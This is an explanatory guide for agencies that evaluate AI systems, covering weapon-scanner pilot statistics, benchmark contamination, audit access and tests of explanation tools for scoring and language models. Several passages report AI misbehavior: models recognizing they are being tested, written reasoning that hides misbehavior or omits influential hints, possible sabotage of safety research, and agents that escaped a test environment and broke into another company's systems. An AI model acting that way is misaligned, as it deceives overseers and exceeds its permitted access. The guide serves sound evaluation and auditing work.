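False alarms occurred in 4.29% of scans. Given the sample size, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 3.5% and 5.1%. If all 12 knives came from alarms, about 9% of the alarms found one, but the police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or tools that riders are allowed to carry. CBS News reported that Mayor Eric Adams had predicted that "every turnstile" would eventually be able to identify guns. At the pilot's rate, every million riders scanned would set off about 43,000 false alarms.

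The pilot could not show whether the scanners can detect guns. They found none, which could mean that nobody carried a gun through or that somebody did and the scanner missed it. To measure detection, the police would have had to send testers through with weapons, and the published figures include no such trial. By the rule of three, the pilot shows only that the scanners would find a gun in fewer than about 1 in 900 scans under similar conditions.

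The city also published no pass mark, so it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure. ArcaMax reported that Adams called the program "very impressive" in late August, two months before the figures came out. The Legal Aid Society, which opposed the scanners, called the results "objectively a failure". The police did not disclose how long each screening took, how many officers it required or how many riders refused. The number of refusals matters a lot because a person carrying a gun has a reason to refuse.

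City & State (2024) reported that Evolv's chief executive had warned against using the technology in the subway, so there was reason to doubt before the pilot that results from other places would carry over. It also reported that the police said they had not paid for the pilot or signed a contract. A free trial still uses officers' time and causes false alarms, so it deserves the same preparation as a paid one.

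### Why a good benchmark score may not transfer

A supplier may reply that its model has already done well on a respected benchmark, so the agency does not need to run a test. Benchmarks are cheap and make models easy to compare. A very bad score is a useful warning, but a good score is harder to interpret.

Some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found a weakness in nearly every paper. Only about half of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused existing material. For example, an exam that students take without calculators has numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles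 the larger or more awkward numbers an agency encounters when it calculates benefits to the cent. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and I see no reason to expect those to be better.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks with similar subjects agree. Tests of reasoning or knowledge mostly ranked the models alike. Tests of bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly, and some pairs were nearly unrelated or inversely related. The researchers caution that these concepts may have several separate dimensions, so weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. Still, a good score on one bias test is poor evidence for a general claim that a model is unbiased.

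A low accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used bias test, can reflect poor reasoning as well as bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. This accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. The scoring method also affects the rankings. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a subject did.

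Another problem is that a model may have seen the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and published test questions easily end up in it. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems, than on the originals. OpenAI worried that contamination had affected Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. New questions reduce the risk of contamination, but with only 20 of them, even a model that solved them all could have a true failure rate of up to 14%. Suppliers can also game a public test, for instance by training a model on similar questions. An agency's unpublished case files are much less exposed to either problem.

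Some language models also show signs of recognizing that they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such signs in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic said this did not undermine its view that the model was safe, but called it an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. Apollo Research later found much higher rates in Astra, whose written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the lower setting. Because of this test awareness and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

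A model that mentions a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. When OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol only on simulated coding tasks in which neither had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. That suggests awareness does not explain the improvement. But a model may recognize a test without writing this down, and OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehavior.

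The best remedy so far is to make tests resemble ordinary work. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant, then simulated tasks taken from their own staff's use of it. When they asked models to tell the simulations from records of real use, the most accurate model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models could still identify the scenarios designed to elicit sabotage, so the method works better for routine tasks than for dramatic ones. That suits agencies, which mostly have routine tasks and keep records of them. Test awareness is not a concern with the benefits agency's screening system, which is a simple scoring model that only calculates a number from the application.

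### What different levels of access reveal

So far, the agency has needed only to feed cases into the system and read the results. Whether deeper access is worth insisting on depends on what the assessor wants to learn.

| Access | What an assessor can check | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Error rates and gaps between groups on chosen cases | Why errors happen, and whether the supplier ran the right model |
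| Model internals | Signs of deception or substitution in the model's intermediate calculations | Whether those signs mean the same thing in new situations |
| Records and staff | Training data, version history, past incidents and who approved what | How the system behaves on new cases, unless the assessor can also run it |

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured some of these trade-offs. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, how far they could see into a model and how many queries they could make. Size stands in for a real auditor's computing power.

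In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Internal access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs. For its bias test, the benefits agency would probably learn more from running a large number of applications through the model than from internal access.

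Another task was to detect whether a developer had answered the auditor's query with the model's output for a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored this on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries they made, and they improved only with deeper access. An agency can largely avoid this problem by running the system on its own computers and confirming which version it installed.

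In the third task, the auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models, and more data partly made up for missing access. They scored 0.90 on the same scale with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Access to deeper layers added very little. These scores are for the type of lie the auditors had trained on. On other types, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, so a supplier's claim that its lie detector is 99% accurate would need the same scrutiny as any other accuracy claim.

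The study covers three tasks, two of which use small artificial models with only five inputs, so its figures can't be applied directly to other audits. Its broader lesson is that an agency should decide what it wants to know before it negotiates over access. If a supplier refuses to let the agency inspect the model's internals, the agency can sometimes accept more test queries instead.

The experiments did not cover records and staff, which can reveal things that testing cannot, such as an incident at another customer. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of the most advanced AI companies should see governance records and interview staff, with the extent of access depending on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. They define four levels of assurance, and consider the first the peak of current practice and the top two not yet feasible.

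Investigations at a company's offices can also leave large gaps. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers from the nonprofit METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

### What government testers can do for other agencies

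Few agencies could negotiate access to an unreleased model, but specialist government bodies sometimes can. AISI tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release, and designed a new test for Astra in response to recent incidents in which models attacked real software projects. It has also published Inspect, an evaluation framework that other public bodies can use. AISI's method of building realistic tests from staff records would suit an agency that wants to test a chatbot on its own correspondence.

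AISI's findings concern the underlying model and a narrow set of severe risks. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage of safety research in any of the four models they tested, but that doesn't show whether a chatbot gives correct advice about housing benefit. They also acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught. They could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. With Astra, AISI could not yet tell how much the model's attacks depended on its suspicion that the targets were simulated, and was running further experiments to find out.

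The closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that works with AI companies on testing, particularly for national security risks. The US government can also influence when a model is released. In June 2026, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government and, at the government's request, first released it only to a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI did not specify in the card which office made the request. Early access helps a purchasing agency only if the testers are allowed to share what they learn.

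NIST's tests of face recognition software are closer to what most buyers need, because they compare many companies' products on the same task. A buyer would still have to check the product with its own cameras and population. An agency that receives a result from a government tester should ask which version the tester used, with what instructions and safeguards, and on how many cases. If its own setup differs, the agency can use the result to shortlist a supplier, then run its own test before signing a contract.

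## Checking "glass box" claims about systems that score or classify

The benefits agency can learn from measured error rates how often its screening system flags the wrong people, but not why it flagged a particular applicant. The startup's "glass box" tool is supposed to explain that. Before testing it, the agency has to decide who will read the explanations and what they will use them for.

### What the explanation is for

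A caseworker has to decide whether a flagged file was flagged correctly, so the evidence for an explanation should show that caseworkers catch more wrong flags with it than without it. An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know which personal data the system used and how they affected the result. The agency needs proof that this information is true and that ordinary people can use it to spot a mistake. An auditor looks for faults that nobody has noticed, such as a score that depends on which office received the application, so the tool should be able to reveal a fault planted on purpose. Success with one of these readers doesn't show that an explanation will work for the others, since the system's full code, for example, might be very useful to an auditor but useless to most applicants.

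In the European Union, people have a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a court or regulator,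 which then weighs both sides' interests.

The important words for a buyer are "actually applied", because an account that reads well but doesn't match the system's calculation would presumably fall short. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it would be risky for an agency to assume that it is exempt because a caseworker reviews each flag. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that in an earlier case, SCHUFA, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a third party "draws strongly" on it. An agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow the score may fall under the same rule.

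An explanation may not be enough to win a dispute. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) sorts legal challenges and inquiries by how much evidence the challengers could see. In Idaho, people who contested automated decisions about Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes, got full access and won. In Indiana, people who challenged the state's automated welfare system got no access, and their challenge failed. The pattern doesn't always hold, since California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits although the challengers had seen no evidence. Access may also be easier to get in cases that are already strong. Still, the agency should keep the inputs, model version and score behind each decision, because nobody can check an explanation later without them.

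### Models that people can read

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. The explainable boosting machine behind Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, is an additive model, which gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₃(*x*₃) + …

Here *b* is a starting value, each *x* is a fact about the applicant, and each *f* is a curve that anyone can plot and read. Explainable boosting machines learn such curves from data. Microsoft Research developed them, and they are available in a free software package, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025).

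Suppose an additive model scores one housing benefit application as follows, with invented figures:

| Factor | This applicant | Value read from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.6 |
| Months since the agency last verified income | 14 | +0.9 |
| Address changes in the past year | 2 | +0.4 |
| Rent compared with the district average | 10% higher | −0.2 |
| Total | | −1.5 |

A standard formula, 1/(1 + *e*^−total), turns the total into an estimated risk of 18%. The calculation uses only these four numbers, so the explanation is faithful by construction. If the caseworker knows that a colleague verified the applicant's income last week, she can look up the value for zero months. If it is −0.1, the total falls to −2.5 and the risk to about 8%.

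A model with 200 curves is hard to understand, and some additive models include terms for pairs of factors, which a single curve can't show. The curves also show only how the model predicts risk, which may differ from the actual risk. If predicted risk rises with address changes, that may be because past investigators looked harder at people who had moved.

### Explanations added afterwards

When a model is too complicated to read, suppliers often add feature attribution, a post-hoc method that gives each factor a share of the credit for a score. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

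A system with two factors is enough to show how this works. An applicant who has neither moved recently nor works for themselves scores 10. Moving alone raises the score to 20, self-employment alone leaves it at 10, and the two together raise it to 60. For an applicant with both, SHAP has to divide up the 50 points above the starting score:

| Order of adding the factors | Points for moving | Points for self-employment |
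|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 10 | 40 |
| Self-employment first | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The shares correctly add up to 50. But a caseworker who reads "self-employment: +20" may conclude that self-employed people score 20 points higher, when self-employment alone adds nothing. Another method, which measures something different by removing each factor in turn from the finished score, would give equally correct figures of 50 points for moving and 40 for self-employment.

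Related factors cause more trouble. Suppose a model gives 100 points to everyone who has moved and ignores nationality, but half of all applicants are foreign nationals who have moved and the other half are citizens who have not. The average score is 50, so there are again 50 points to explain for a foreign applicant. One version of SHAP varies each factor separately and gives all 50 points to moving. Another version accounts for the link between the factors and gives 25 points to moving and 25 to nationality, because knowing someone's nationality reveals whether they moved. An applicant given that explanation would think the agency had held her nationality against her. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two versions can contradict each other on ordinary tables of data, and recommends the one that varies factors separately as the default for models built from decision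 trees. An agency therefore needs to know which version a supplier used, not only that it used SHAP.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that governments and others should use interpretable models instead of relying on separate explanations of black-box models. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it always matched the original model, it could replace it. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and the reader can't tell which one. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well using factors that the model never uses. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated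 it with a formula that included race and accused it of depending on race. Rudin argued that this didn't follow, because COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Rudin also argued that complexity causes mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, most forms will contain at least one error.

The most contested part of the argument is that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes, or nearly so, on structured data (tables of meaningful facts, such as an agency's files). On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS did about as well as three computer-learned rules. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable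 too if its owner published it. Some models are black boxes only because they are secret, and a buyer can get access to those by refusing to sign a contract without disclosure.

Critics reply that complicated models are sometimes more accurate, and that good explanations can restore most of the clarity the buyer loses. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. Applied to screening, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random faulty application above a random sound one, so the black box would rank 17 more pairs correctly per 1,000. The study also used the explanations themselves to make predictions, and these came close to the black box. This is a useful measure of how much an explanation leaves out, but an individual applicant's explanation can still be wrong even when the average gap is small.

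Other recent results favor Rudin. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 on health survey data, and its strongest rival scored 0.8440. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the same type of model ranked above XGBoost, a popular black box, on a set of regression problems, where a model predicts a quantity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, the type of task involved in screening.

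An agency therefore has to fit both kinds of model to its own data. Rudin proposed banning black boxes in some high-stakes uses wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require suppliers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. A buyer can already ask for those results without new legislation, and because the software is free, a supplier has little excuse for never having tried interpretable models. If the black box is clearly better, the agency has to find out whether its explanations can be trusted.

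### Scrambling the model

If an explanation stays the same after everything the model learned is erased, it can't be describing what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. They replaced the model's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer. Separately, they shuffled the correct answers in the training data and trained a new model, which could only memorize the shuffled answers. A method passes if its maps change substantially in both tests.

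Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the model the researchers had scrambled. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. With some other methods, a bird's outline remained visible after heavy scrambling, although the map's underlying values no longer matched the original on which parts counted for or against the answer. A reviewer who looked only at the pictures could have approved an explanation of a scrambled model.

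*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the answer. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but not enough to reject it. A pass proves even less, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong. The same procedure should work for a scoring system. The supplier shuffles the outcomes in a copy of the training data, retrains the system on that copy, and generates new explanations for the same files. The listed reasons should change.

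### Planting a cause

A more demanding test is to give a model a known fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a model to tell birds from dogs, but placed every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The model learned to rely on the backgrounds, and could sort pictures of backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The explanations highlighted the backgrounds, scoring between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to the expected result, where 1 is identical. They were much less helpful when the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. The explanations for those images looked much like the ones from a model trained with the right labels.

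People also struggled to act on what the explanations showed. Fifty-four participants played quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for sale. The median rating for the model with the background fault was 2 or 3, depending on the explanation method, and some participants recommended it. Participants firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

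In that experiment the researchers knew what to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in training images. The explanation methods could generally pick out the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but had difficulty with the blur. Some also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it, which would lead an auditor to investigate a fault that doesn't exist.

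The study then tested 200 people, warning only some of them about possible planted signals. Participants without a warning gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw one. Those who saw an explanation were more hesitant, but no method led them to reject the model conclusively. Among participants with a warning, only those using concept activation rejected it conclusively. That method measures how strongly a model responds to an idea the user has defined in advance, such as "hospital tag". However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, using a different measure, that some methods may detect unknown signals. Until it is clearer whether they can, an auditor should list suspected faults and test for each one.

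All these experiments used images, so the results may not carry over to benefit applications. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a free set of tests that includes tables of data. The tests use small models built by hand, so the right explanation is known in advance. In one model, a second factor cancels the effect of the first, as when a normal temperature means little because the patient has just taken fever medicine. Using these tests, the researchers found that a popular software library did not implement a method as expected. An agency can run such tests on a general-purpose explanation tool without access to the supplier's model.

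### Comparing methods on the same case

The agency can also run two or more explanation methods on the same files and see whether they give the same reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree. They then compared six methods on measures including the share of top factors that two methods had in common and whether they agreed on the direction of each effect. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, with only seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 factors.

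Practitioners had no good way to settle these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know which to choose. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier evidence of "fair washing", in which a party with a stake chooses or shapes explanations to make a model look benign.

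Disagreement between the methods doesn't prove that either is wrong, because they may measure different things, as in the example of the applicant who had moved. Agreement is also only weak evidence that they are right, since similar methods can share a flaw. A reasonable pass condition is that the methods usually agree on the top three factors and whether each raises or lowers the result, and that the supplier can explain the cases where they don't.

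Even a single explanation method can give unstable results. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a classifier fixed and grouped age into bands. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the setup, the SHAP value for age changed a lot although the classification did not. The ranking of the factors barely changed, which suggests that a tool should show caseworkers the order of the reasons instead of exact points. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behavior around one case, was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs.

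### Testing the people who use it

A faithful explanation may still not help anyone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on this question, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four had a model that used either two factors or eight, and saw either its full formula or only its prediction. The fifth had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between them had to come from the presentation.

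People who saw the two-factor formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they were no more likely to follow the model's predictions than people with the eight-factor black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. The study also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored the odd layout. Participants who could see this formula corrected the mistake less than those who could not.

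A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave similar results. In the third, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with the formula corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The formula had probably given people too much information to notice that an apartment was unusual. An agency could use both remedies by having caseworkers form a view before they see the score and by marking unusual files.

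The agency shouldn't assume that its trained caseworkers would react the same way as members of the public guessing apartment prices. Later work suggests the effect depends on the task. In the three user studies of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations were best at helping people overrule wrong predictions in one task and worst in another, where the differences were not statistically significant.

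Suppliers rarely have evidence of this kind. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found only 128 with a human study. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that researchers test whether explanation systems meet their specifications far more often than they test whether the systems help users. Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute. In the first apartment experiment, people with the simple formula reported more confidence in the model than people with the eight-factor black box, but followed it no more closely.

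### A test plan for an eligibility tool

Suppose the startup now offers a glass-box tool that recommends whether an applicant is eligible for housing benefit and gives three reasons. The agency first asks whether the reasons come directly from the model or from a separate method. It then sets the pass marks in advance, as it did for the accuracy test. The pass marks below are invented.

| Test | Procedure | Pass mark |
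|---|---|---|
| Recalculation, for an interpretable model | Recompute 300 scores from the published curves | Every score matches, apart from rounding |
| Reset | In 300 recommended refusals, set the three listed factors to typical values and run the model again | At least 279 refusals disappear, and far fewer when the agency resets three random factors |
| Scrambling | Train a copy on shuffled outcomes and explain the same 100 files | On average, less than one of the three reasons stays the same |
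| Planted cause | Train a copy on data that label everyone from one office ineligible | The office is among the reasons in 90% of affected files, and in at most 5% with the original model |
| Repetition | Explain 200 files ten times each | The same three reasons appear in 95% of runs |
| "What if" statements | Change the data as the applicant's letter describes and run the model again | All 300 statements are true |
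| Caseworkers | Give 60 caseworkers files that include wrong recommendations, half of them with reasons and half without | Those with reasons catch more errors |
| Applicants | Give 30 volunteers a letter based on a file with one false entry | At least 24 find the entry |

If the model is interpretable and passes the recalculation test, the agency can skip the reset, scrambling and repetition tests, because the model calculates its scores directly from the curves. If the recalculated scores don't match the model's, the startup may have published curves from an older version, or the "glass box" may be an explanation separate from the model.

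The reset test uses the 90% threshold from the rewritten "fully transparent" claim, plus a margin for chance, which raises the pass mark to 279 out of 300. The comparison with random factors matters because some refusals may be so close to the cut-off that almost any change would reverse them.

The agency first has to confirm that the copy learned the planted fault. It can take files from other offices that the copy classifies as eligible, change only the office, and count how many become refusals. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as faulty in their 2022 study when a similar rate was above 85%. An auditor who doesn't know what the agency planted should then examine the copy, since that is closer to a real audit. If the startup won't train a copy, the agency can attach the explanation tool to a small model of its own, provided the tool works with any model. This would test the method,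 but not how well it explains the startup's model.

The "what if" statements matter most for letters to applicants, because the CJEU said this kind of explanation might suffice. They are also the easiest to check. If 300 statements are checked and all are true, the rule of three puts the rate of false ones below about 1%. The test with volunteers is much less precise, and it should include people who find official letters difficult.

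The test with caseworkers is the most expensive. If each caseworker judges five wrong recommendations, each of the two groups of 30 has 150 chances to catch an error. That gives the agency a reasonable chance of noticing an improvement from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught, but not one from 50% to 55%, especially because one person's answers tend to be similar. The agency should also count how often caseworkers overrule correct recommendations, since someone who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. If the reasons are faithful but caseworkers catch fewer errors when they see them, the agency can still give the tool to its auditors and leave the reasons off the caseworkers' screens.

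## Checking explainability claims about language models

The benefits agency can test an eligibility tool's reasons because a scoring model has a fixed list of factors, which the agency can change one at a time. A language model has no such list; it accepts any text and calculates each word of its answer from billions of learned numbers. If the agency wants an assistant that reads applicants' letters and drafts replies about housing benefit, the startup might offer a "glass box" version that displays the model's written reasoning, labels for patterns in its internal activity, and the sources and steps behind each draft. Each display comes from a different process, so the agency needs separate evidence for each.

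### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces these steps the same way it produces the answer, one word or part of a word at a time. It then continues from the text it has written, so the steps can influence the answer, and a caseworker who reads them may notice that the model misread a letter or used an outdated rule. But the model does most of its calculation without writing anything down, so a factor can change the answer without appearing in the steps.

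The caseworker may not even see the original reasoning steps. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the interfaces that software developers use to access Claude and OpenAI's models return only a summary, typically written by a cheaper, less capable model.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2025. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, while the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a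 Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Those models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, most of them newer, and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed the answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. An applicant who writes "your office already told me I qualify" is giving a hint similar to the last two, which could sway a draft without being mentioned in the reasoning.

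These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young got an overall rate of 82.6% with a second way of detecting mentions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice Chen's figure, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of a mention. A supplier that quotes a faithfulness rate should therefore provide the hints and the scoring rule. The agency also needs to know whether the rate describes the model's reasoning or its final answers. In a rougher keyword search, Young found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

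Some researchers think hint tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make the model reconsider an option, and the reasons it then writes down might be the ones that determined the answer. Hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on ordinary prompts too, but only rarely. It concluded that written reasoning is better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. That seems true for the agency too. A caseworker who finds a mistake in the reasoning has good reason to distrust the draft, but sound reasoning doesn't show that the draft is correct.

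A supplier can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. Such explanations contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), they helped other models predict how each tested model would respond to related inputs, but even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that a model can explain the same input differently on different runs, so one convincing explanation in a sales demonstration proves very little.

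The agency can check explanations more directly by editing the prompt. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 responses. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code were misleading the model. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

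If the assistant's reasoning lists an applicant's change of address as the cause of a refusal, the agency can remove the change of address from the letter, generate 30 new drafts and count the refusals. It should also edit details missing from the reasoning, such as the applicant's name or nationality. If those edits change the drafts, the reasoning has left out a cause. With 30 drafts per version, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues automated the whole process, from spotting odd behavior to testing explanations, for about $2 per investigation, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

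### Labels for internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller model that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a fixed starting value, each *d* is a pattern called a feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment. Another language model usually reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "mentions of living rooms". The startup's panel would show the caseworker which labeled features were active while the assistant wrote its draft.

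At best, this shows that the model's activity contained something related to the label. It doesn't show that the feature caused the draft, and the label may be wrong or too broad. The dictionary may also be missing features that matter. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced the data fairly well. The fourth recovered 43%.

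Korznikov and colleagues also adapted the scrambling test used on image explanations. They trained sparse autoencoders on real language models while keeping an important part of each autoencoder fixed at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well labels fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 for picking out known concepts, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model, compared with 0.72. A supplier could therefore truthfully report a high interpretability score for features that are mostly random.

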